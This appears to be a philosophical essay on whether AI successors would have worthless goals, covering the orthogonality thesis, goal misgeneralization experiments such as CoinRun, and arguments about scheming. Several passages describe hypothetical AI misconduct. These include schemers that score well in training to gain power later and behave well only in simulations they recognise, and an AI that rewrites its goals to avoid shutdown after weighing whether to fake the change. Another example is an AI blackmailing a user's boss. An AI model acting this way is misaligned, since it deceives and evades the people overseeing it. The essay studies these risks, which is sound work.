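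Even a complete lack of correlation between intelligence and goals would not make W likely. Suppose developers gave worthwhile goals to 95% of AIs at every level of intelligence. Whether an AI's goals were worthwhile would then be statistically independent of its intelligence, but the probability of W would be 0.05. Independence means that P(W | intelligence) equals P(W), whatever the value of P(W). To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, someone would also have to assume that an AI's goals resemble a random draw from the enormous space of possible goals. This is a counting argument, and it needs its own defence.

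Arbital also appeals to the size of that space. If we specify minds with a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, each of which might have any given property. The entry admits that this argument works for any property. It supports the existence of minds with magnificent goals as well as it supports the existence of paperclip makers.

Bostrom's one remark about what people are likely to build is that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. If he is right, this is evidence for W. But it is a claim about engineering, and someone can accept the orthogonality thesis while rejecting this claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that the claim actually asserts a fairly strong relationship between being an AI and having certain goals. Which goals are easy to produce also depends on the method. A short formula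 for paperclips may be easier to write than one for human values, but developers who train a system on human writing don't specify its goals with a formula.

The essay lists ways in which the relationship might instead be reassuring. Most developers want AIs with human-compatible motives, and such AIs may be no harder to produce than any others. Copying evolved brains might be the most practical route to advanced AI, in which case the copies would inherit evolved motives. It might be impossible to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The author does not claim that any of these is probable. All are compatible with Bostrom's thesis, except the strictest form of the last, and each would lower the probability of W.

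### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question whether the possibility claim is relevant. They take the usual argument for AI risk to have two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise requires general intelligence like ours but greater, while the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which looks for ways to reach a given goal and never questions it. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same worry applies to successors, because an AI that could run a civilisation would presumably need general intelligence.

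Müller and Cannon's main illustration is a program that plays Go. Existing programs play far better than any human but are not dangerous, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why an AI that can think this far beyond the game could not think a little further and realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Humans do this when, for example, an adult playing chess with a young child decides that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and lets the child win.

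In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent AI could consider the question but would rarely change its final goal as a result. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its mind, that standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep its present goal.

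Häggström deals with the Go program's missing moral thoughts in a similar way. The program can understand the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility", but if "utility" means games won, the sentence is false. A more intelligent agent is better at avoiding false beliefs, so we would no more expect superintelligence to lead the program to believe this sentence than to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

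The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and find a more fundamental measure of worth. Häggström answered that an AI which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". This defence makes the thesis nearly true by definition, so it tells us little about real AIs. If people build AIs whose goals allow for replacement by worthier ones, those AIs may well make the switch. Humans seem to have goals somewhat like this, although Häggström attributes our flexibility to confusion about what we want.

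If Müller and Cannon are right that the thesis needs substantial new arguments before anyone should believe it of general intelligence, the argument that W is possible is weaker, but W has not been shown to be impossible. When people reflect on their goals, they sometimes improve them, sometimes keep them, and sometimes end up with worse ones. To exclude W, someone would have to show that reflection always leads a sufficiently intelligent agent away from worthless goals.

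### Could a good reasoner keep a worthless goal?

A moral realist, who thinks some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants, may claim to have shown this. If it is a fact that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, an agent that can master mathematics and physics should be able to discover that fact, and a rational agent that discovered it would act on it.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues against the realist's conclusion, but begins a summary of the paper with evidence for it, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. This suggests that intelligence and decency go together to some degree among humans, who already share most of their motives. But intelligence does not guarantee decency even among humans, since there were exceptions, of whom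 Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at predicting and planning. He can know in advance that he will suffer on Tuesday like anyone else, so making him better at forecasting would not help. The realist needs him to have a further ability, a sensitivity to reasons for wanting one thing rather than another, and has to show that this ability always accompanies the kind of intelligence that lets an agent take over the world.

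Häggström says the realist needs three claims together: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that learns it will act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute every part of it. He is sceptical of it but concedes that it would undermine his reply to Lindenfors. That reply assumes that an AI can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which no highly intelligent agent could have if the Tall Order held.

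The third claim is stronger than it may look. Many philosophers accept some link between moral judgement and motivation, a view called internalism. According to Arbital, they usually mean that a person who calls an act right is partly saying that they have a motive to do it. That is compatible with a paperclip maximiser that never makes moral judgements. The realist needs the much less common view that what is right must motivate anyone who understands it. Dung likewise holds that the argument from realism and internalism rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

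Suppose a paperclip maximiser can predict with great accuracy everything humans will say and think about right and wrong. A determined realist can still say that it doesn't truly understand morality. But if whatever it has failed to grasp puts it at no practical disadvantage, it could take over the future anyway, and the distinction would not help someone deciding on a handover.

The Tall Order would also protect value rather than people. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. An AI that followed it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Humanity would be gone, but the future would be full of value according to that morality, so W would be false.

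### Agents that rewrite their own goals

A successor's goals might also change for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers might turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would guess that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later makes the function easier for them to read. It expects to produce more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

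Changing its utility function can benefit the AI in a way that good behaviour alone cannot, because others can partly observe the function and will treat the AI accordingly. In the story, the AI considers keeping its goals and only pretending to have changed them, but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it.

How much an AI changes its goal depends on the other agents it faces. If it is by far the most powerful, it has no need to please the others and can keep its original goal. With a few strong rivals, it will probably make some changes. Under fierce competition with equals, it may replace almost its entire utility function with one that helps it survive. Miller and colleagues therefore reject the claim that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, but they accept that nearly every combination is possible in some environment. The possibility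 of W requires only the second claim, and a lone successor with full control is in an environment where nothing pressures it to give up a worthless goal.

Rival successors might converge on goals that win bargains and deter threats, but such goals need not be worth anything. In the story's more hopeful ending, nearly all the surviving AIs give a little weight to human welfare as part of their deals with one another, but only because one AI adopted that concern early on, when its programmers could still turn it off.

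### Intelligence that comes with values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that an intelligent agent's reasoning is separate from its goals. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival and growth. An animal's eyes, for example, pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the rest, rather than recording everything neutrally for later evaluation. Heylighen thinks any real intelligence has to work like this, because otherwise there is too much to consider. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 possible games. An agent uses its values to judge what is relevant, so it can ignore nearly all of the possibilities.

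Heylighen argues that language models solve the problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong", because that is how people write. Asked to design a system for making paperclips, it will look for steps that seem plausible by ordinary human standards. Heylighen says there is zero probability that it would propose using human bodies as raw material, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems.

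The argument from relevance supports less than this. It shows that an intelligent agent can't examine everything and needs some way to judge which steps are promising. But that judgement can serve a narrow goal. Chess programs play superbly without examining 10^88 games, and how they evaluate positions has nothing to do with kindness or suffering. A paperclip maker could similarly learn which actions tend to lead to paperclips. The agent needs a great many instrumental values, but its final goal can still be worthless.

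Even if Heylighen is right about language models, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. It requires only that some possible agent combine high intelligence with a given goal, and Arbital explicitly allows that some designs suit only certain goals. Heylighen's claim might matter a good deal to how likely W is if successors descend from language models, although a probability of zero is hard to accept. Heylighen elsewhere mentions that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and recommends guardrails against this. If ordinary human standards always filtered out unethical steps, these guardrails would be unnecessary.

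Heylighen also makes an exception for AI agents that grow and copy themselves regardless of their usefulness to humans. Selection favours whatever spreads, so it could favour agents whose values conflict with ours. This exception would cover a successor civilisation that maintained, expanded and replaced itself without human help. The reassuring part of the argument applies to systems whose goals come from their users, who would no longer be in charge after a handover.

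### What this does to u

None of the objections shows that W is impossible. If the thesis is true of AIs that people could build, and at least some of the goals it covers are worthless, then nobody can exclude a bleak prior for giving a high probability to something impossible. If every coherent distribution over the possibilities is admissible, the advocate of a bleak prior needs to show nothing more.

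The strict evidential standard is almost as permissive. Under a more usable version, we check whether a probability of 0.9 for W fits what people know about how AIs acquire their goals. The thesis doesn't help with this, because someone who gives W a probability of 0.05 and someone who gives it 0.9 can both already be certain of the thesis. In a contamination set, the thesis allows the stray share ε to fall on W, but it doesn't determine how large ε should be.

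The thesis can change the opinion of someone who gave some credence to its being false. Let r be the probability of the Tall Order, and let q be the probability of W if the Tall Order fails. Assume that when it holds, the successor is intelligent enough to discover the true morality, and the future it creates has value. Then

P(W) = (1 − r)q.

Häggström makes the qualitative version of this point about existential risk: allowing for the Tall Order lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. If q is 0.9, r has to exceed one third to bring the probability of W below 0.6, the break-even point in the handover example. Since r is the probability that three disputed claims are all true, this takes a good deal of confidence in each of them. The table gives each claim the same probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

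| Probability of each claim | r | P(W) when q = 0.9 | Verdict if this is the bleakest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.88 | keep control |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.79 | keep control |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.59 | hand over |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.24 | hand over |

A realist might make the weaker claim that moral truth only makes good goals more likely. Suppose that, with probability r, there is a moral truth that halves the chance of W. Then P(W) is 0.9(1 − r/2), which is below 0.6 only if r exceeds two thirds.

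If the credal set contains even one distribution with r at 0.03 and q at 0.9, u is at least 0.87. The realist would have to show that doubting the Tall Order is unreasonable to lower u by this route, but many careful philosophers doubt it.

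## Does training give AI systems arbitrary goals?

The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals real AI systems will have, and that depends on how people make them. Developers of modern AI systems start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings. They change those settings a little at a time in whatever direction improves the network's score on some task, usually by a method called gradient descent. They don't write a goal into the system. If gradient descent tends to produce systems with goals that nobody chose, a prior that makes W likely has some support from engineering as well as from logic.

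### From rewarded behaviour to unintended goals

The argument starts from the fact that training scores what a system does, not why it does it. Many different goals would lead to the same high-scoring behaviour in training but to different actions in situations unlike training. Most of these goals are not what the trainers intended, so the system will probably end up with a different goal from the intended one.

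Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. An online supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, imagines training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to end up with a jumble of them, which could lead it to pursue almost any outcome once it was much smarter and had more control over its surroundings.

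Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet few people try to donate sperm or eggs for the chance of having hundreds of children. Another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, attributes this mismatch to evolution producing whatever was easiest to produce. A squirrel would need to understand winter, hunger and mating to store nuts for the sake of reproducing, whereas an instinct for hoarding nuts works well enough without that understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also tends to reinforce whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. Sometimes the training data can't distinguish between two targets. If people rate an AI's answers, for example, the ratings may fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" equally well.

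In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges claims that this pessimism rests on the number of possible goals. Gyges compares it with the creationist argument that working proteins can't have evolved because almost no possible protein works. That calculation treats each protein as a random draw, but selection modifies proteins that already work. An AI's goals aren't random draws either, because they come from human data, tasks that humans chose and earlier AI systems. This is a good objection to any conclusion that rests only on the number of possible goals. The squirrel argument rests instead on the claim that training favours goals that are easy-to-learn proxies. Researchers can test that claim in small systems.

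### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

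The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. The agent might also have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to go right. Other agents failed in similar ways. One trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another was rewarded for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

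*CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a rerun of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The failure was fairly easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to go for coins placed anywhere.

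So a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but "go right" is hardly an arbitrary one. Countless stranger goals fit the training levels just as well, such as "get the coin if there is an even number of enemies, and otherwise go right". If training had picked among them at random, agents trained from different random starting points should have behaved differently, but Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across runs. Similarly, the agent learned to look for coins after the fix, although some bizarre rule could have matched the 2% of altered levels and failed everywhere else.

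### Counting the schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers systems that, unlike the CoinRun agent, understand that they are being trained. If one of them wants as many paperclips as possible over all time and expects to gain power later by scoring well now, it will score well whatever the trainers reward. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as a means to getting power later, for itself or for other AIs.

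Suppose the trainers reward collecting gold coins. A system can score well by wanting gold coins, something that goes closely with them, or the reward itself, which are all quite specific goals. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, so long as it wants them over a long enough period for power to be useful. So there are many more high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring systems. According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer unless we have further reason to expect otherwise.

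Carlsmith doubts the last step. It would follow if training were equally likely to produce each high-scoring system, but schemers as a group may differ from the others in ways that affect training. He compares this with guessing where Bob ate dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a random pick would probably be Chinese. But if Bob chooses a cuisine first and prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants matters much less.

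Counting can also neglect how strongly training selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, and people still manage to build cars. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can cut the range of possible goals in half, a hundred steps' worth of selection cancels those odds, and training a very large model might take more than a million steps. The same arithmetic applies to W. If worthless goals outnumber worthwhile ones by 2^100 to 1, and training favours worthwhile goals by k halvings, the odds of W are 2^(100 − k) to 1:

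| Halvings in favour of worthwhile goals (k) | Probability of W | Verdict in the handover example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost exactly 1 | keep control |
| 95 | 0.97 | keep control |
| 99 | 0.67 | keep control |
| 100 | 0.50 | hand over |
| 105 | 0.03 | hand over |

The probability falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within about ten halvings, so it depends almost entirely on whether k is above or below 100. We can't learn that from the count itself, and a long training run doesn't guarantee a large k. A training step can favour one goal over another only if the two lead to different scores or one is easier for the network to implement. A schemer and an honest system that behave identically get the same score. Carlsmith's main hope here is that schemers may perform worse because they have to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is safe to misbehave yet.

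Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. The number of ways still matters a little, since he wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of an AI that plays along because it wants its developers to get pay rises. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that understands its situation and is slightly more capable than humans.

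Scheming is not the same as having worthless goals. A schemer might have a worthwhile goal, such as happiness, and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal without scheming. Even if every schemer had worthless goals, a 25% chance of scheming would bring the probability of W up to 0.6 only if non-schemers had about a 47% chance of having worthless goals too.

### The argument that networks must overfit

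The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to do well on new examples, because doing well requires computing a fairly specific function, while an overfitted network can do almost anything with new examples. If the number of ways to reach an outcome were a good guide to its likelihood, training would nearly always produce an overfitted network.

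Belrose and Pope work through an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers. With 10,000 possible values for each number, there are 100 million addition problems, and the sums can take 19,999 values. The network trains on just 992 problems. The number of functions that get all of those right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. The share of functions that get more than half of those problems right is too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Real networks do learn to add. Wider networks also usually generalise better than narrow ones, whereas the counting argument implies that they should do worse, because larger networks can represent even more bad functions.

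Real networks can represent overfitted solutions, so such solutions must be rare for some other reason. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training "poisoned" networks, which were rewarded both for fitting their training examples and for failing on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks got nearly everything right in training but did about as well as chance on new data, even though their parameters were similar to those of good networks. In one case, the poisoned networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%, while ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, despite the many bad solutions it could have reached.

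Belrose and Pope apply the parallel to the hazy argument as well. The same reasoning would give substantial weight to overfitting, because there seem to be lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training. Many researchers once thought overfitting deserved that weight, but the evidence proved them wrong.

### Indifference and inner goals

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails if we apply it to every angle at which a die could in principle come to rest, because the die would then often stop on a corner. It also fails if we describe the possibilities too coarsely. Any event either happens or doesn't, so the rule would give every event a probability of 1/2.

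Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer applies it only to fundamental variables, meaning those that explain the others. This could help the counting argument for schemers, because if an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours. The parallel with overfitting would then fail. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, and they also deny that goals are fundamental in this way. They reject the picture of a mind with an all-purpose planning engine and a separate goal that could be swapped without changing the rest. They think training is unlikely to produce such a mind, because an engine ready to serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information irrelevant to the goal it has. In their view, an AI learns a collection of habits that different situations trigger,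 and we talk about its goal to summarise the resulting behaviour.

Belrose and Pope make the same point about evolution. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because in a frog's world, frogs with either goal would catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope think this puzzle arises only if there is an exact inner goal for selection to get right. In their view, evolution just had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

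That may be true of frogs, but it weakens the original argument less than it seems to. The frog's habits still affect what it does when someone flicks a black pellet past it. Langosco and colleagues likewise moved the coin to see what their agent would do, and they defined its goal by its behaviour. Rewarded behaviour can differ from intended behaviour in a new situation whether or not the system has a goal slot.

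In another example, Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a lawsuit, and picks the safest. They doubt that it would blackmail anyone to avoid being sued, even with an unlimited supply of plans. They expect it to find plans that fool the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. Such a system doesn't scheme, but the plans it picks would be of little use. W is a hypothesis about what a successor pursues, and if goals are patterns in behaviour, a successor could still follow a worthless pattern.

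### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith replies that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone knew how large networks behave. A guess made in ignorance can be wrong even if the method behind it is sound. If Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we would probably guess that he spent his free afternoon at the cinema. Learning that he played golf instead would not be a reason to become confident that he also avoided the city's thousand Chinese restaurants.

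He also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give any particular resident a low probability of being the murderer, even though the murderer wasn't chosen by a fair lottery. As for goals, a person who books a flight because they want to visit New York has a goal in their head that explains the booking. An AI that planned in the same way would literally have goals.

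The Bob example understates the evidence, because researchers have watched networks generalise many times on many tasks. If Bob repeatedly passed up the common option for a rarer one, we would infer something about his tastes. Carlsmith accepts this kind of inference but asks what training favours. If it favours simple functions, that would explain why networks don't overfit, but it might also help schemers, which are free to have very simple goals. If it favours systems that act consistently in training and afterwards, that doesn't obviously exclude a schemer, which pursues the same goal throughout.

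Steven Byrnes, in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that a proper count already takes simplicity into account, because many settings of a network compute the same simple function, while few compute any one complicated function. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise. He thinks misaligned goals are still more likely, since it takes less information to specify a mind with some random goal than a mind whose goal is to be helpful. Zack Davis asks in the same thread what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. It adds little as far as W is concerned, because W depends on which goals are simple for a particular kind of network after a particular kind of training, and we can't learn that by listing possible goals.

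### Dividing up the possible goals

The principle of indifference can give W almost any probability, depending on how we divide up the possible goals. If we divide them into worthwhile and worthless, W gets 1/2. If we divide them into worthwhile, paperclips, staples and cubes, it gets 3/4. In the handover example, keeping control is worth 40, while handing over is worth 50 under the first division and 25 under the second. Whether to hand over therefore depends on whether we count the worthless goals as one possibility or three. An optimist could split the worthwhile goals into happiness, knowledge, beauty and friendship and keep the worthless ones as a single category, which gives W 1/5. In general, with *a* worthwhile categories and *b* worthless ones, W gets *b*/(*a* + *b*), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

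A more careful definition of a random goal has the same problem. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function, under which every outcome is equally likely to get any given utility. Every outcome is therefore equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If k of the n possible outcomes are worthwhile, the chance that the favourite is worthwhile is k/n (ignoring ties), but k and n both depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Tarsney uses this definition to study which means are useful for most goals, which doesn't require predicting which goals training will produce.

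Counting categories therefore gives us no reason to believe that W has a probability of 3/4. A prior of 3/4 may still belong in the credal set, because the same method also produced the figures of 1/2 and 1/5, and conflicts like this are a standard reason to use a set of priors. A person who finds it arbitrary to pick one figure can keep all three. In that case u is 3/4 and the maxmin rule keeps human control, so someone who refutes the argument that W is likely may still have to act as if it were.

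Whether this reasoning works depends on the standard of admissibility. Under the strict evidential standard, a prior doesn't need an argument in its favour, so refuting such an argument doesn't exclude the prior. Under a standard that requires some positive reason to take a prior seriously, the refutation excludes any prior supported only by a count of categories. If the admissible priors form a contamination set, the refutation may change the best guess, but it doesn't determine ε.

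Even under the evidential standard, the argument for admitting a bleak prior also admits bleaker ones. If we may divide the worthless goals into three categories, we may also divide them into 99 or 999, which gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. If the set includes every such division, u is effectively 1 and the problem of belief inertia returns. Stopping at 3/4 or 0.9 requires grounds for preferring some divisions to others. The obvious place to look for those grounds is in how training works, which is also where an opponent has to look for grounds to exclude the bleak prior.

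### Evidence about what training favours

Belrose and Pope assign spontaneous scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. To justify a number that low, they need positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. Refuting arguments for scheming is not enough, because if the principle of indifference is invalid, there is no neutral starting probability to return to.

Their best evidence is that networks generalise. This counts overwhelmingly against the idea that training picks at random from all the functions that fit the training data, but it does much less to distinguish between two systems that both give good answers. A schemer would pass a test on new addition problems, and "go right" works in any new level with the coin on the right. Overturning a prior of 0.9 for W requires evidence stronger than six to one, and success on tests that resemble training could be almost equally likely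 whether or not W is true.

They also briefly argue that networks have built-in tendencies against scheming, and promise a fuller treatment elsewhere. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. But a model that writes out its reasoning can build a long chain from many short steps. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. This is some evidence against scheming, but networks can learn abrupt changes when the task requires them, as when one "not" reverses the right answer to a question. Neither tendency would prevent a failure like CoinRun's, because the agent there does the same simple thing before and after the coin moves.

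The opposing case is also weak. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals sometimes misgeneralize but finds no known example that comes close to what an argument for catastrophe requires. Many of the examples depend on very simple systems, such as the agent that hoarded keys. A language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He also points out that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

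Thorstad's criticism leaves advocates of a bleak prior without a track record to cite, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the prior. An AI that can explain why a goal is mistaken may have that goal anyway. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with whether AIs would seize power at humanity's expense, whereas in a handover people would give it to them.

Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a more specific reason to expect human-like goals. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so their motives can involve concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from early on. This weakens the squirrel analogy, since the intended goal may be among the easier ones to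 learn. Carlsmith thinks early access to human concepts makes human-like motives more likely, but he still finds it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives.

Broader training worked as a remedy in CoinRun because the researchers could put coins in unusual places before the test. Developers can't put an AI in control of the long-run future a few times to see what it does. They can simulate such situations, but a schemer that recognised the simulation would behave well in it. Belrose and Pope themselves list as a major open question which of a system's learned patterns become more influential in situations unlike its training.

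## Would a future shaped by alien goals be worthless?

W combines the claim that a successor's final goals are worthless with the claim that a future shaped by those goals therefore has no positive value. The orthogonality thesis and the arguments about training concern only the first claim. Even if paperclips are worthless, a civilisation that makes them could be full of minds that enjoy the work, and its future might then have some value.

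Let v be the value of a future in which the successor's goals are worthless, on the scale where worthwhile goals give 100 and human control gives 40. Until now v has been 0. Since it can now vary, let u be the highest probability that any admitted prior gives to worthless goals, whatever sort of future they lead to. On a prior that gives worthless goals probability p, handing over is worth

100(1 − p) + vp,

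which equals 40 when p = 60/(100 − v). With v at 0, the break-even point is 0.6, as before. With v at 20 it rises to 0.75. A prior of 0.7 would then favour handing over, by 44 to 40, when it used to favour keeping control.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, suggests a way to give such figures a meaning, by comparing futures with gambles. On this approach, v is 20 if a guaranteed paperclip civilisation is exactly as good as a 20% chance of a future with worthwhile goals and an 80% chance of extinction with nothing valuable afterwards.

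### Losing one part of value

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that v is close to 0 even for successors whose goals are nearly right. He imagines a mind with almost all of our values except boredom, which finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third lacks only our concern for conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that no one is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thinks each of these futures has lost nearly everything of value. He claims that more than one part of human value is this important, but not that every part is.

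Some people find it parochial to call such a future worthless, and would happily leave the galaxy to aliens who care about their own pursuits. Yudkowsky would welcome a civilisation whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he suspects that these people are picturing conscious beings with varied and enjoyable lives. Consciousness, variety and enjoyment are things humans happen to value, and an agent that wants something else has no reason to bring them about.

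Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model in which one flaw can remove most of a future's value. Suppose that the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth 0.05, but it would be worth 0.81 if we averaged the factors instead of multiplying them. The fragility of value therefore depends on how its parts combine, and the model assumes that they multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this assumption with everyday examples, such as a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression.

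The answer also depends on what the parts of value are. A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, should welcome a mind that replays the best possible experience forever. On this view, a future without consciousness would have no value, but losing boredom would not make the future any worse. Yudkowsky's first two cases will persuade only people who already value variety or contact with reality.

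Someone who rejects fragility can still think that a paperclip future has no value, because a paperclip maximiser lacks every part of human value, not just one. Fragility mostly affects p, since if near misses are worthless too, the hope that AIs trained on human writing will have roughly human goals is less reassuring. *On the fragility of values*, an online discussion, contains the opposite argument, that values are reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the danger is in leaving something out. On this view, a successor that pursued a complete set of human values alongside some unrelated goal could still create a good world, provided that satisfying those values interfered little with the other goal.

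### An automated PepsiCo

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with the many people who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. These people agree that a universe of paperclips would be bad but doubt that real AIs would want anything so dull. Christiano thinks their optimism comes from comparing AIs to children. We could just as well compare them to companies, he argues, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its own strange version of maximising profit. He allows that this might turn out to be valuable in itself. He doesn't regard either comparison as accurate, but he thinks nobody has shown that the comparison to children is better. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) quotes this passage and responds to it.

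Christiano also distinguishes an AI that deserves moral concern from one whose goals we should want it to achieve. If an AI can suffer, we have reason to treat it well, but that isn't a reason to let it decide what happens to the galaxy. He worries that people will confuse the two, especially once companies can build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic.

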